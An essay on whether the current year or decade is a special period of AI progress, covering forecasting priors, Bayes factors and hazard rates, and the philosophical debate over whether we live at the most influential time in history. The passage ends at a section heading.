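# Is this a special period of AI progress? Estimating the chance for any given year

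## What would make a period of AI progress special?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human thought. It dates from the mid-twentieth century and has alternated between excitement and neglect since then. The present boom rests on deep learning, in which a large network of simple computing units adjusts itself to fit a large number of examples. Many people who build these systems believe the current decade, or even the current year, is unlike any other in the field's history. Some say the same about human history. How likely they are to be right depends a good deal on what they mean by this.

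On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI that greatly surpasses people in every field, and that "how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence" for the world to come. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he thought the remaining gaps were only in specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer in intelligence. The day before, as Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving*, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had not yet finished checking the proof.

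### Four claims

Wang's few sentences run together several assertions that one can accept or reject separately. With one more that often travels in their company, they make four:

1. The speed claim: AI capabilities improve faster than they did before.
2. The inputs claim: the resources that go into AI, chiefly computing power and researchers, grow at a rate that cannot last.
3. The arrival claim: transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives within the period.
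4. The influence claim: people alive in the period have unusual influence on the long-run future.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the speed claim on 1 December 2026. In Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* he says that progress accelerated during the year and that he expects it to accelerate again in 2027. His company came close to the influence claim in the same week, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described the choice of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as among "the most consequential questions of our time". All four appear together in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a long essay from an organisation that advises people on careers, last updated in October 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.)

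A quantity that doubles every year gains more each year than it did the year before, so under steady exponential growth, a record gain doesn't make a year special. For speed to make a period special, the doubling time itself must have shortened. 80,000 Hours says this has happened with the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four, though whether the measurements support this is a separate question.

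By contrast, we can judge whether a trend "cannot last" mostly by arithmetic. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. Three more tenfold increases would give it three million, and four more after that would exceed the world's population. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power available to AI triples every year. Chip factories and power stations limit that growth because they take years to build.

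### Each claim can hold without the others

Chess shows that AI can reach a major milestone in a particular year without progressing faster than usual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Ratings rose steadily, with no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. Yet machine chess became superhuman in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Steady progress was enough to pass the champion's level eventually, and the year that happened was decisive even though the pace had not changed. The one notable jump, worth four years of progress, came in 2008, and new test hardware seems to explain part of it. (The ratings cover programs on standard hardware, so they are evidence about the field rather than about Deep Blue itself.) Progress from beginner to superhuman play took about 49 years,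 according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

Inputs to research can grow rapidly while the pace of progress stays flat or even falls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example from outside AI in a lecture at the October 2026 meeting of the International Monetary Fund. According to *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown rapidly. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the number of researchers may have to grow exponentially just to keep the pace constant, so even ordinary progress would require an unsustainable rise in inputs.

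A well-informed sceptic might predict rapid progress that still leaves people as the bottleneck. As 80,000 Hours puts the case, AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks, such as much of mathematics and programming, but stay poor at long, messy ones that have no quickly checkable answer. Suppose programming is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster. The other half still takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 55% of the former time, and output less than doubles. In such a world, capability scores could rise faster than ever while people still limited output.

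Influence is the feature most easily separated from the others. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, still shapes how people type, though 1878 was not a year of explosive progress in typing. On a larger scale, suppose that governments agreed this decade never to build superintelligence and that the agreement held. The arrival claim would be false, but the people who made the agreement would have had enormous influence. Superintelligence could also arrive soon without anyone having influenced its character, if that character would have been the same whatever people did. Wang called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to develop it safely, which amounts to saying that the influence claim needs a separate defense.

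The claims are related, even though one can be true without the others. 80,000 Hours argues that if AGI comes from adding computing power and researchers, it is most likely to appear while both are growing fastest. Evidence for one claim can therefore raise the probability of another, but it isn't enough to establish it. For example, someone who has shown that spending is unsustainable still needs to argue that it will produce something transformative.

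### How large a change counts

The arrival claim depends on what "transformative" means. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) examines how earlier technologies changed societies and concludes that every transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that even a motivated group with the knowledge and resources to try could not undo it. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many areas of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time), and the paper uses these differences to define three levels of transformative change.

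| Level | What changes, practically irreversibly | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, and so extreme that measures of human progress and well-being change radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

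The claims that AI will be "bigger than electricity" and "like electricity" are one level apart, and a forecast is hard to score unless it specifies the level. Here, "transformative AI" means the top level, which matches the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's older definition of it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by potential because nobody can be certain in advance which level a given system will reach. They also note that there is no clear historical case of a single technology producing a top-level change by itself. Clusters of technologies produced such changes together with other changes in society, though AI may be such a cluster under one name.

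### Three questions about a single year

The question "Is this year special?" is also ambiguous about time. Someone could be asking whether a special period begins this year, whether this year falls within one, or whether the decisive event happens this year. The probabilities can differ by a large factor.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a special period lasts five years and that one begins every 50 years on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that a special period begins in a given year is 1 in 50, or 2%. The chance that a given year falls within one is 5 in 50, or 10%. If every period contains exactly one decisive event, the chance of that event happening in a given year is also 2%. If only half of the periods contain one, the chance is 1%.

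In real chronologies, the gap between the chance that a year falls within a transformation and the chance that one starts that year can be even wider. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list of five technological transformations, from steam power (1770 to 1800) to the convergence of computers and telecommunications (from about 1980). Four of them began between 1770 and 1980. These lasted 20 to 40 years each and together filled 115 of the 210 years. By that list, a year picked at random from the span had about a 55% chance of falling within a transformation and a little under a 2% chance of being the year one began.

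New information also moves the answers in different directions. If we learn that a five-year period began last year, the chance that this year falls within it becomes 100%, the chance that it begins this year drops to zero, and the chance of the decisive event this year rises from 2% to perhaps 25%. Clark said that the singularity, a time when AI makes science and technology advance too fast for people to keep up, "is here", and that convincing evidence of this had appeared during 2026. He was claiming that we are within such a period, without saying when it began.

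### Priors, evidence and posteriors

The usual tools for such questions come from probability theory and can be explained with the example of a household boiler. All the boiler numbers here are invented.

A family wonders whether its boiler will break down this year. Of every 100 boilers of the same age in the town, 10 break down each year. This 10% frequency is the base rate, and the boilers of the same age are the reference class, the set of cases chosen for comparison. The family can sensibly use 10% as its prior, the probability it gives to a breakdown before seeing a particular piece of evidence, such as the condition of its own boiler.

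Then the boiler starts to knock. Suppose that 60% of boilers about to fail make this noise, and 15% of the others do. The noise is therefore four times as likely if a breakdown is coming as if it isn't. This ratio is the Bayes factor. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by the Bayes factor gives 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13. The family's posterior, its probability after the evidence, is therefore 31%.

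The choice of reference class matters as much as the knocking. If only 4 in 100 of all the boilers in town, old and new, fail each year, the same knocking gives a posterior of 14%. In disputes about AI, both sides often agree about the evidence but disagree widely about the reference class. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says that her startup will be the next Google. Startups are a large reference class, and nearly all of them fail to become Google, so the useful question is what makes this one different. In the same essay, changing the reference class raises the prior for living in "the most important century" from less than one in ten million to about one in a thousand.

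Wang's announcement is weak evidence by this measure, because the heads of AI companies have commercial reasons to announce something momentous whether or not it is true. If the chance of such an announcement is 90% in years when it is true and 60% in other years (again, invented figures), the Bayes factor is 1.5, which would raise a prior of 10% to about 14%.

The remaining term is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose that 100 new boilers have a constant hazard rate of 10%. Then 10 break down for the first time in the first year, 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, and about 8 of the remaining 81 in the third. The number falls each year because fewer boilers remain, even though the hazard rate stays the same.

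When there is no reference class to count, the oldest remedy is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* successes in *n* trials. "Success" just means the event being counted. If a family owns a boiler of a make that nobody else has, and it has run for eight years without a breakdown, the estimated chance of a breakdown in the ninth year is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. The rule works as though you had already seen one extra success and one extra failure before the count began. It is weakest at the start, when it puts the chance of a breakdown in the first year at one half. That is implausible given what buyers know about boilers in general, which the rule doesn't use.

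### From a long forecast to a yearly chance

Forecasters usually state a cumulative chance, such as 50% within ten years. It is tempting to divide by ten and call it 5% a year, but a hazard of 5% leaves a 60% chance that nothing happens in ten years. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For a cumulative chance *P* the yearly hazard is therefore

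*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

A 50% chance within ten years comes to a 6.7% chance in each year, given that the event has not happened before then. Seen from today, the chance that it happens in the tenth year is 3.6%, since it may well have happened sooner.

Few forecasts imply a constant hazard. In 2021 Karnofsky gave a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. (He had in mind AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.) With the first figure taken as exactly 10%, the formula gives these yearly chances:

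| Span | Cumulative chance at its end | Yearly hazard within it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 2036–2060 | 50% | 2.4% |
| 2060–2100 | 67% | 1.0% |

The cumulative chance can only rise, but the hazard more than triples and then falls by more than half. The forecast therefore contains a special period in the middle of the century, which is hard to see in the original three numbers.

### Periods that only hindsight reveals

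In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, released *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), a paper on machine translation. The paper proposed the transformer, a network design that relates the words of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention, without the step-by-step processing of earlier designs. From English to German, the transformer beat the best earlier systems by just over 2 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. From English to French, it set a record for a single model after three and a half days of training on eight processors. It also did well at parsing English sentences.

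Nearly every large language model of the following years descends from this design. TechSpot notes that few people outside the research community knew at the time what the paper would lead to. An observer in 2017 could measure a two-point gain in translation and a reduction in training time, both real but modest. The paper became important because of what other people later built on it, which no measurement made in 2017 could have captured. An observer that summer therefore could not have told whether a special period was beginning, even if one was.

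Economic effects take even longer to appear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that broadly useful technologies often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions. The decisive step may therefore not show up in productivity statistics for years.

It is also common to misjudge AI progress for months, rather than for years as happened with the transformer. 80,000 Hours recalls that in 2024 many observers thought progress was stalling, just as companies were learning to train models to reason through problems step by step. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of tasks, and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his own profession.

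The four claims differ in how easily they can be checked. Anyone with access to company accounts and chip sales can check the growth of inputs now, and a change of speed shows up after enough further measurements. Arrival at the top level would eventually be hard to miss. The influence claim is about the whole long-run future, and nobody alive will see enough of that to settle it, so any estimate of its probability depends unusually heavily on the prior.

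## How likely is it, before any evidence about AI, that we live at the most influential time?

The influence claim predates the present boom in AI. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought humanity was gaining the power to destroy or transform itself, and would be safer once it had spread to other planets. Parfit said this in passing, in books about other subjects. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) found a single argument for the claim, in a talk that Parfit gave at Oxford in 2015. Parfit argued that asteroids and other disasters threaten a civilisation less once it lives in more than one place.

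Two pictures of the future can make the claim plausible. In the first, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", technology lets people destroy themselves some centuries before they become wise enough or spread out enough to be safe. In the second, some technology, most likely superintelligence, lets whoever controls it fix their values permanently, which philosophers call value lock-in. Either picture supports Parfit's claim only if the danger eventually falls and the people living through it can reduce it. Otherwise there is no long future to protect, or those people have no influence over it.

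### What counts as influence

To help donors decide whether to give now or later, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then rather than investing it. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund also grows about sevenfold relative to the economy over that period. A donor who cares about the next billion years loses almost nothing by waiting two centuries, so waiting looks right unless the present offers opportunities that won't recur.

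Unlike importance in the everyday sense, influence in this sense requires both an opportunity to change history and the knowledge to use it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics but didn't bother, counts as highly influential despite having changed nothing. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all later history doesn't count if they had no way of knowing it.

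MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "very most" as the top million. This wording causes problems later because it concerns people rather than centuries and makes a vast future part of the claim.

### The base-rate argument

MacAskill begins with the self-sampling assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers in your reference class. For example, if you live in Scotland, which has 5.4 million people, your chance of being among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million before you consider any evidence about how funny you are. In general, if *n* people will ever live, your prior probability of being among the *m* who rank highest on any property is *m*/*n*.

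The number *n* could be very large. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. If only a billion people lived in each century, there would be 10¹⁶ people to come. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be 10²⁴. The prior chance of being among the top million would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack. MacAskill's argument doesn't need numbers that extreme, because even with a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million.

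Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, so the last premise is about how strong the evidence would have to be. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 changes the odds from 1 in 99,999,999 against to 1 in 9 against, if odds are written as the chance for divided by the chance against. The Bayes factor is the new odds divided by the old, about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence, but his figure fits only the usual definition.) A randomised trial that just reaches the conventional threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for a time of perils or a coming lock-in consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened. MacAskill can't see why such arguments should count as evidence three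 million times as strong as a well-run trial, and he suspects that reasoning that leads to such an extraordinary conclusion contains a mistake.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), an earlier version of the argument, directly estimates how strong the evidence is. If we live at the hinge of history, we would certainly see signs of it. If we don't, we might still see such signs, as people could have during the Reformation or the world wars. MacAskill put the chance of seeing such signs in a century that isn't the hinge at 1 in 100, as if only one century in the past 10,000 years had looked like the hinge to those living in it. He thought this figure was generous to his opponents. It gives a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. After weighing broader considerations, he gave the present century a 0.1% to 1% chance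 of being the most influential, and said that the range felt made-up and unstable. Many people who shared his concern for the distant future put the chance above 30%.

These premises do lead to the conclusion. But the prior does nearly all the work, and most critics have aimed at it.

### When the length of the future is uncertain

Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim can be true only if humanity does survive, since it requires an astronomical number of future people. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction, which is nearly the opposite of what Parfit meant.

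Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, suggests a repair: require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. Someone who fears extinction this century can accept that. It's tempting to think the prior stays just as low, because the expected number is still enormous, but this confuses two kinds of average. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. If we knew that *N* was *n*, the chance of being among the top million of them would be 1/*n*. Since we don't know, we have to average over the possibilities:

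P(top million) = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*),

where E stands for the expected value. The tempting calculation uses 1/E(*N*) instead. The two agree only if *N* is certain. Otherwise E(1/*N*) is larger, sometimes by many orders of magnitude, because short futures dominate the first average and long futures dominate the second.

MacAskill (2019) originally made this mistake, with centuries in place of people. He assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. The expected number of centuries is then at least a million, so he took 1 in a million as the prior that this century is the most influential. But if civilisation otherwise lasts 1,000 centuries (an invented figure), the expected number is still about a million, while the correct prior is about 1 in 1,000, because there is a 99.99% chance that there are only 1,000 centuries. In March 2020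 he corrected the text to say that the prior is 1/*n* *given* that civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and that the claim under test is that this century is the most influential and has an enormous future ahead of it.

Mogensen considers a more extreme case, in which humanity, now 7.7 billion strong, has a one-in-ten chance of leaving no further generation. If that happens, *N* is 7,700, so this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the probability of being in the top million. The other 90% of cases can only add to that probability, however many trillions of people might live in them. The result is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is still demanding but far below 10 million.

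However, this gain comes entirely from futures that end soon. If trillions of people are still to come, the prior is as tiny as before. MacAskill can also fairly say that people who believe in lock-in do hold the joint claim, since they expect a vast future if this century goes well. Mogensen shows that someone can think the present is decisive without holding that claim.

The case also shows that the answer depends heavily on whether we ask about people or times. The figure of 1 in 77,000 is the chance that a person stands out among their own contemporaries. If we ask instead whether any later generation will be more influential than this one, a 10% chance that there are no later generations means at least a 10% chance that the answer is no. The present generation would then be the most influential by default, which is a weaker sense than Parfit had in mind but still relevant to a donor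 deciding whether to save for later.

Counting past people doesn't justify the low prior. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. But nobody can send money to the past, and MacAskill himself believes that people today are more influential than any before them.

### Events that can happen only once

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on the risks to humanity's survival, rejects the idea that influence is equally likely to peak at any time. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so early periods should get more of the probability. The boilers' first breakdowns clustered early for the same reason.

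Nobody knows the hazard rate of a lock-in, so Ord turns to Laplace's rule. After *n* centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of getting through the first *n* centuries in the first place is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1).

Before any centuries have passed, the chance that the event falls in century *n* + 1 is the product of these two chances, 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which is close to 1/*n*² for large *n*. The tenth century gets a chance of 1 in 110 and the hundredth gets 1 in 10,100, whereas the even spread gives both the same chance.

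*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on hazard rates near zero and near one and halves the result to about 1 in 4,000. He then argues for measuring history in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. This makes the chance of a lock-in or extinction this century about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior. Evidence with a Bayes factor of little more than 2 would raise the 5% to 10%.

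MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. It would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. He also gave a counterexample in which exactly three people will ever live. The rule gives the first person a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. These chances add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential.

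The missing quarter is the chance that no lock-in ever happens. Ord was estimating the chance of an event that may never happen, while MacAskill was estimating the chance of being the most influential person, which someone must be. So Ord said he would not use Laplace's rule for ordinary superlatives in a population of known size, but would use it where one occurrence rules out any others, or where nobody knows how many people will follow. The counterexample works for the most influential person, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong for lock-in.

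Other objections are harder to answer. MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on the reference class. Counting centuries from the beginning of civilisation, about 10,000 years ago, gives a chance of 1 in 102 instead of 1 in 2,002, and counting from the industrial revolution gives more than 1 in 5. Counting lives instead of centuries reduces this problem, because early populations were so small that the early millennia hardly affect the result. But Ord also admitted that his prior implies that the event should already have happened. His formula gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without it. He thought this counted against the prior but didn't quite rule it out.

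The admission matters because Ord had also argued that doubt about the right prior favours his view, since anyone who gives his prior even a modest weight ends up far above MacAskill's figure. But 200,000 years without lock-in should change the weights too. Suppose someone starts with equal weights on Ord's prior and on a rival prior that makes early lock-in almost impossible. A past without lock-in had a 1 in 2,001 chance under Ord's prior and was nearly certain under the rival, so the weight on Ord's prior falls to about 1 in 2,000. His prior now gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000, so it contributes about 1 in 4 million to the overall chance. If the past is instead divided into 20 blocks, each with as many lives as the coming century, both fractions become 1 in 22 and the product is about 1 in 500. Ord conceded that applying the weights this far back would lessen the effect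 or even eliminate it.

He in turn objected to the even spread, and MacAskill never fully met the objection. If humanity went extinct next century, it would hardly be surprising if that century or this one were the most influential. A prior that makes it almost impossible for either century to be the most influential therefore also seems to make extinction next century almost impossible, before anyone has looked at evidence about weapons or diseases. MacAskill replied that a dangerous century need not be an influential one, since people may be unable to reduce the danger or may face greater dangers later. That is true, but someone who relies on this reply needs a reason to think that people can't affect the danger, and the *m*/*n* rule doesn't give one.

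### Being early is the surprising part

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that MacAskill had misidentified the coincidence. If trillions of people are still to come, it is astonishing that we are among the first hundred billion or so, but given that we are this early, it is much less astonishing that we are also influential.

Bayes's theorem makes the point exact. Take the larger of MacAskill's populations, 10²⁴ people. The chance that a random person is among the ten billion most influential is 1 in 10¹⁴, and the chance that a random person is among the first hundred billion is 1 in 10¹³. Someone who knows that she belongs to the early group should therefore put her chance of belonging to the influential group at

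P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × 10⁻¹⁴/10⁻¹³ = P(early | influential)/10.

The size of the future now matters only through P(early | influential), the share of the most influential people who live early. If influence is spread evenly over all people, that share is 1 in 10¹³, which gives MacAskill's prior. If the share is instead 20%, an invented figure, the chance is 2%.

There are ordinary reasons to expect the share to be well above the even spread. The past affects the future, but not the reverse. A single disaster can wipe out a small population on one planet, whereas colonies in distant parts of space may be beyond the reach of any common threat. MacAskill accepts some of this, noting that on one planet almost anyone can communicate with almost anyone else, and a given sum is a larger share of all resources than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. He thinks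 these facts justify a major update towards the influence claim, but that they may remain true for a very long time. People could stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the asteroid belt could send a message from one side to the other in about an hour.

Shlegeris argued that if the self-sampling assumption makes an exceptional position so hard to believe, it should also make us doubt that we are early at all. We would then have to conclude that the future is short or that we live in a simulation of an early period. Few people accept the *m*/*n* prior and follow it that far. Once we accept that we are early, living at the most influential time is much less improbable.

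Karnofsky uses a simpler argument to reach his figure of about 1 in 1,000. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for this being the most important century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if it lasts billions of years, the prior is far lower. He then asks when humanity might launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy, since the century that does so would be a strong candidate for the most important. Civilisation took about 10,000 years to get from its beginnings to computers and space probes, so he thinks it reasonable to expect the launch within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 100. Both estimates average 1 in 1,000 per century.

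Karnofsky gave the present century a chance of 15% to 30%, and he says this leaves a roughly 100-fold gap for evidence to close. Calculated with odds, the Bayes factor needed is between about 180 and 430. That exceeds the 100 that MacAskill was willing to allow in 2019, but only by a factor of about two to four.

The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. MacAskill accepts that the present rate of economic growth is historically rare and can't last. He also accepts that anyone who sees a 10% chance that influence peaks during such growth should see at least a 10% chance that it peaks in a 10,000-year period that includes the present. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is again 1 in 1,000 for each. They then disagree mostly about whether there is evidence strong enough to raise that chance by another factor of a few hundred.

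Karnofsky also distrusts any way of thinking that would reliably convince people living in the most important century that they aren't. This is a weak objection to low priors, which do harm only when people refuse to revise them in response to evidence. A lottery winner, for example, was right to expect to lose, and only had to change her mind once the numbers were drawn.

### Has influence been rising?

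MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on the prior, is that we would want a well-educated European of 1600 to pass his money on to us rather than spend it on improving the long-run future. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He had never heard of most threats to human survival and could have done nothing about them. He also thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian men, so his idea of a better future would have differed sharply from ours.

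According to MacAskill, the same holds less strongly for people in 1920 or 1970. The idea of a nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, and philosophers began to study the ethics of population size seriously only after Parfit's 1984 book. If influence has risen because knowledge has, and knowledge keeps growing, later people should be more influential than we are. They may know, for instance, how large a disaster civilisation can survive, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous good. MacAskill accepts that learning will eventually slow down, and that it will then be time to spend.

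Mogensen replies that nearly all of the evidence compares the present with some earlier date, and does little to show whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. The evidence supports the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us, and MacAskill's own rule gives that claim a low prior.

He also finds it odd that influence should rise over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round. It can rise only because the definition excludes investment, and with it much of what earlier people achieved through their successors. But the line between investment and direct spending is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping the values of an age through its religious institutions as direct spending. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake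 of the distant future, everything that someone concerned with that future does would be investment, and they could not choose between investing and spending directly.

His last reply concerns the donor's choice between spending and saving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of money did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 10 today, whether spent directly or invested. Influence in MacAskill's sense has risen tenfold, but a donor today has no more reason to save than to spend. The trend would favour saving only if it showed that investment had gained on direct spending, and MacAskill doesn't compare the two.

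Shlegeris accepted that influence may be rising but doubted that it could rise for long. If the influence comes from the risk of extinction, that risk must eventually fall close to zero, or there will be no long future to influence. Influence could therefore be rising now and still peak within decades. A rising trend also gives donors who expect a lock-in soon no reason to save their money for later, because nobody could put it to good use after the lock-in.

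### From a century to a decade or a year

Nearly all of these estimates are for a century. The table spreads each one evenly over the decades and years within it. The last row applies the *m*/*n* rule to periods rather than people. It compares the present only with the next 1,000 years, which MacAskill considers as a possible limit on how far ahead anyone can pass on resources.

| Prior | This century | This decade | This year |
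|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill (2019), before his correction | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Karnofsky | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Even spread over the next 1,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rows measure somewhat different things. Ord's figures are for a lock-in or extinction, and the others are for being the most influential or most important period. Even so, the figures differ by a factor of up to 100,000, too wide a range to treat any one of them as *the* prior. The lowest rests on a calculation that its author withdrew, and the highest ignores everything after the year 3000.

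No row in the table gives any single year a high probability. Someone who starts from Karnofsky's figure needs a Bayes factor of about 1,100 to reach a 10% chance for this decade, and about 11,000 to reach the same chance for this year. Even someone who is certain that this is the decisive century, but has no idea when in it the decisive event will come, would give each year only a 1% chance.

The general reasons for thinking our time is unusual can't close that gap. Humanity will probably still be early in its history and living mainly on one planet in 2040, and very likely in 2090 too. These facts raise the probability for the whole period without favouring any decade within it. In 2020, Shlegeris thought it plausible that this was the decisive century, but that the decisive decade was probably a later one. Singling out a decade requires evidence that would look different in other decades,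 such as evidence about the state of AI.

That kind of evidence changed MacAskill's mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from underlying mechanisms had predicted the spread of Covid, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI better than people who expected broad historical trends to continue. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and called the next five or ten years "a special time", partly because AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. These are reasons to trust the evidence more, and one can accept them and still use the *m*/*n* rule.

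## Does the history of economic growth make a turning point now more likely?

MacAskill and his critics agree that the world economy is growing unusually fast and can't do so forever. The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are the benchmark for transformative AI, were also the times when growth sped up most. If we can work out how often such changes in growth happen, we have a base rate for the arrival claim that doesn't depend on AI companies' announcements.

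### Growth that can't last 80 more centuries

World output has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone can remember, so such growth seems normal. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that it is a brief exception. Growth of 2% a year doubles the economy every 35 years, and over 8,200 years it would multiply the economy by

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could reach another galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

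The exact limit makes little difference to when growth must end. If Karnofsky's limit is too low by a factor of a million, 2% annual growth would reach the true limit only about 700 years later. The growth rate matters more. At 1% a year, the economy would take about 16,000 years to reach Karnofsky's limit, which is still short compared with the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Energy may limit growth much sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

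Some readers objected that value need not depend on matter, because people could keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky replied at length in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. In his original essay, he grants that we can imagine such technology but says it would transform life far more than anything in history has. The present kind of growth would therefore end whether or not the technology arrives.

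It could fade into stagnation, a catastrophe could end it, or it could first accelerate towards the limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years. Karnofsky concludes that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, whatever happens next. (The exception is a future in which the economy repeatedly collapses and recovers.)

A common reaction was "call me in a few thousand years". In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds by looking at history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom a few thousand years is a short time. This defends the claim about our era, but it doesn't help pick out a year, because the argument applies equally well to 1960 and 2026. If the present regime were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance would be 0.012% for a given year and 0.12%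 for a given decade, though there may be no turning point at all if growth fades gradually.

### Growth modes and their base rate

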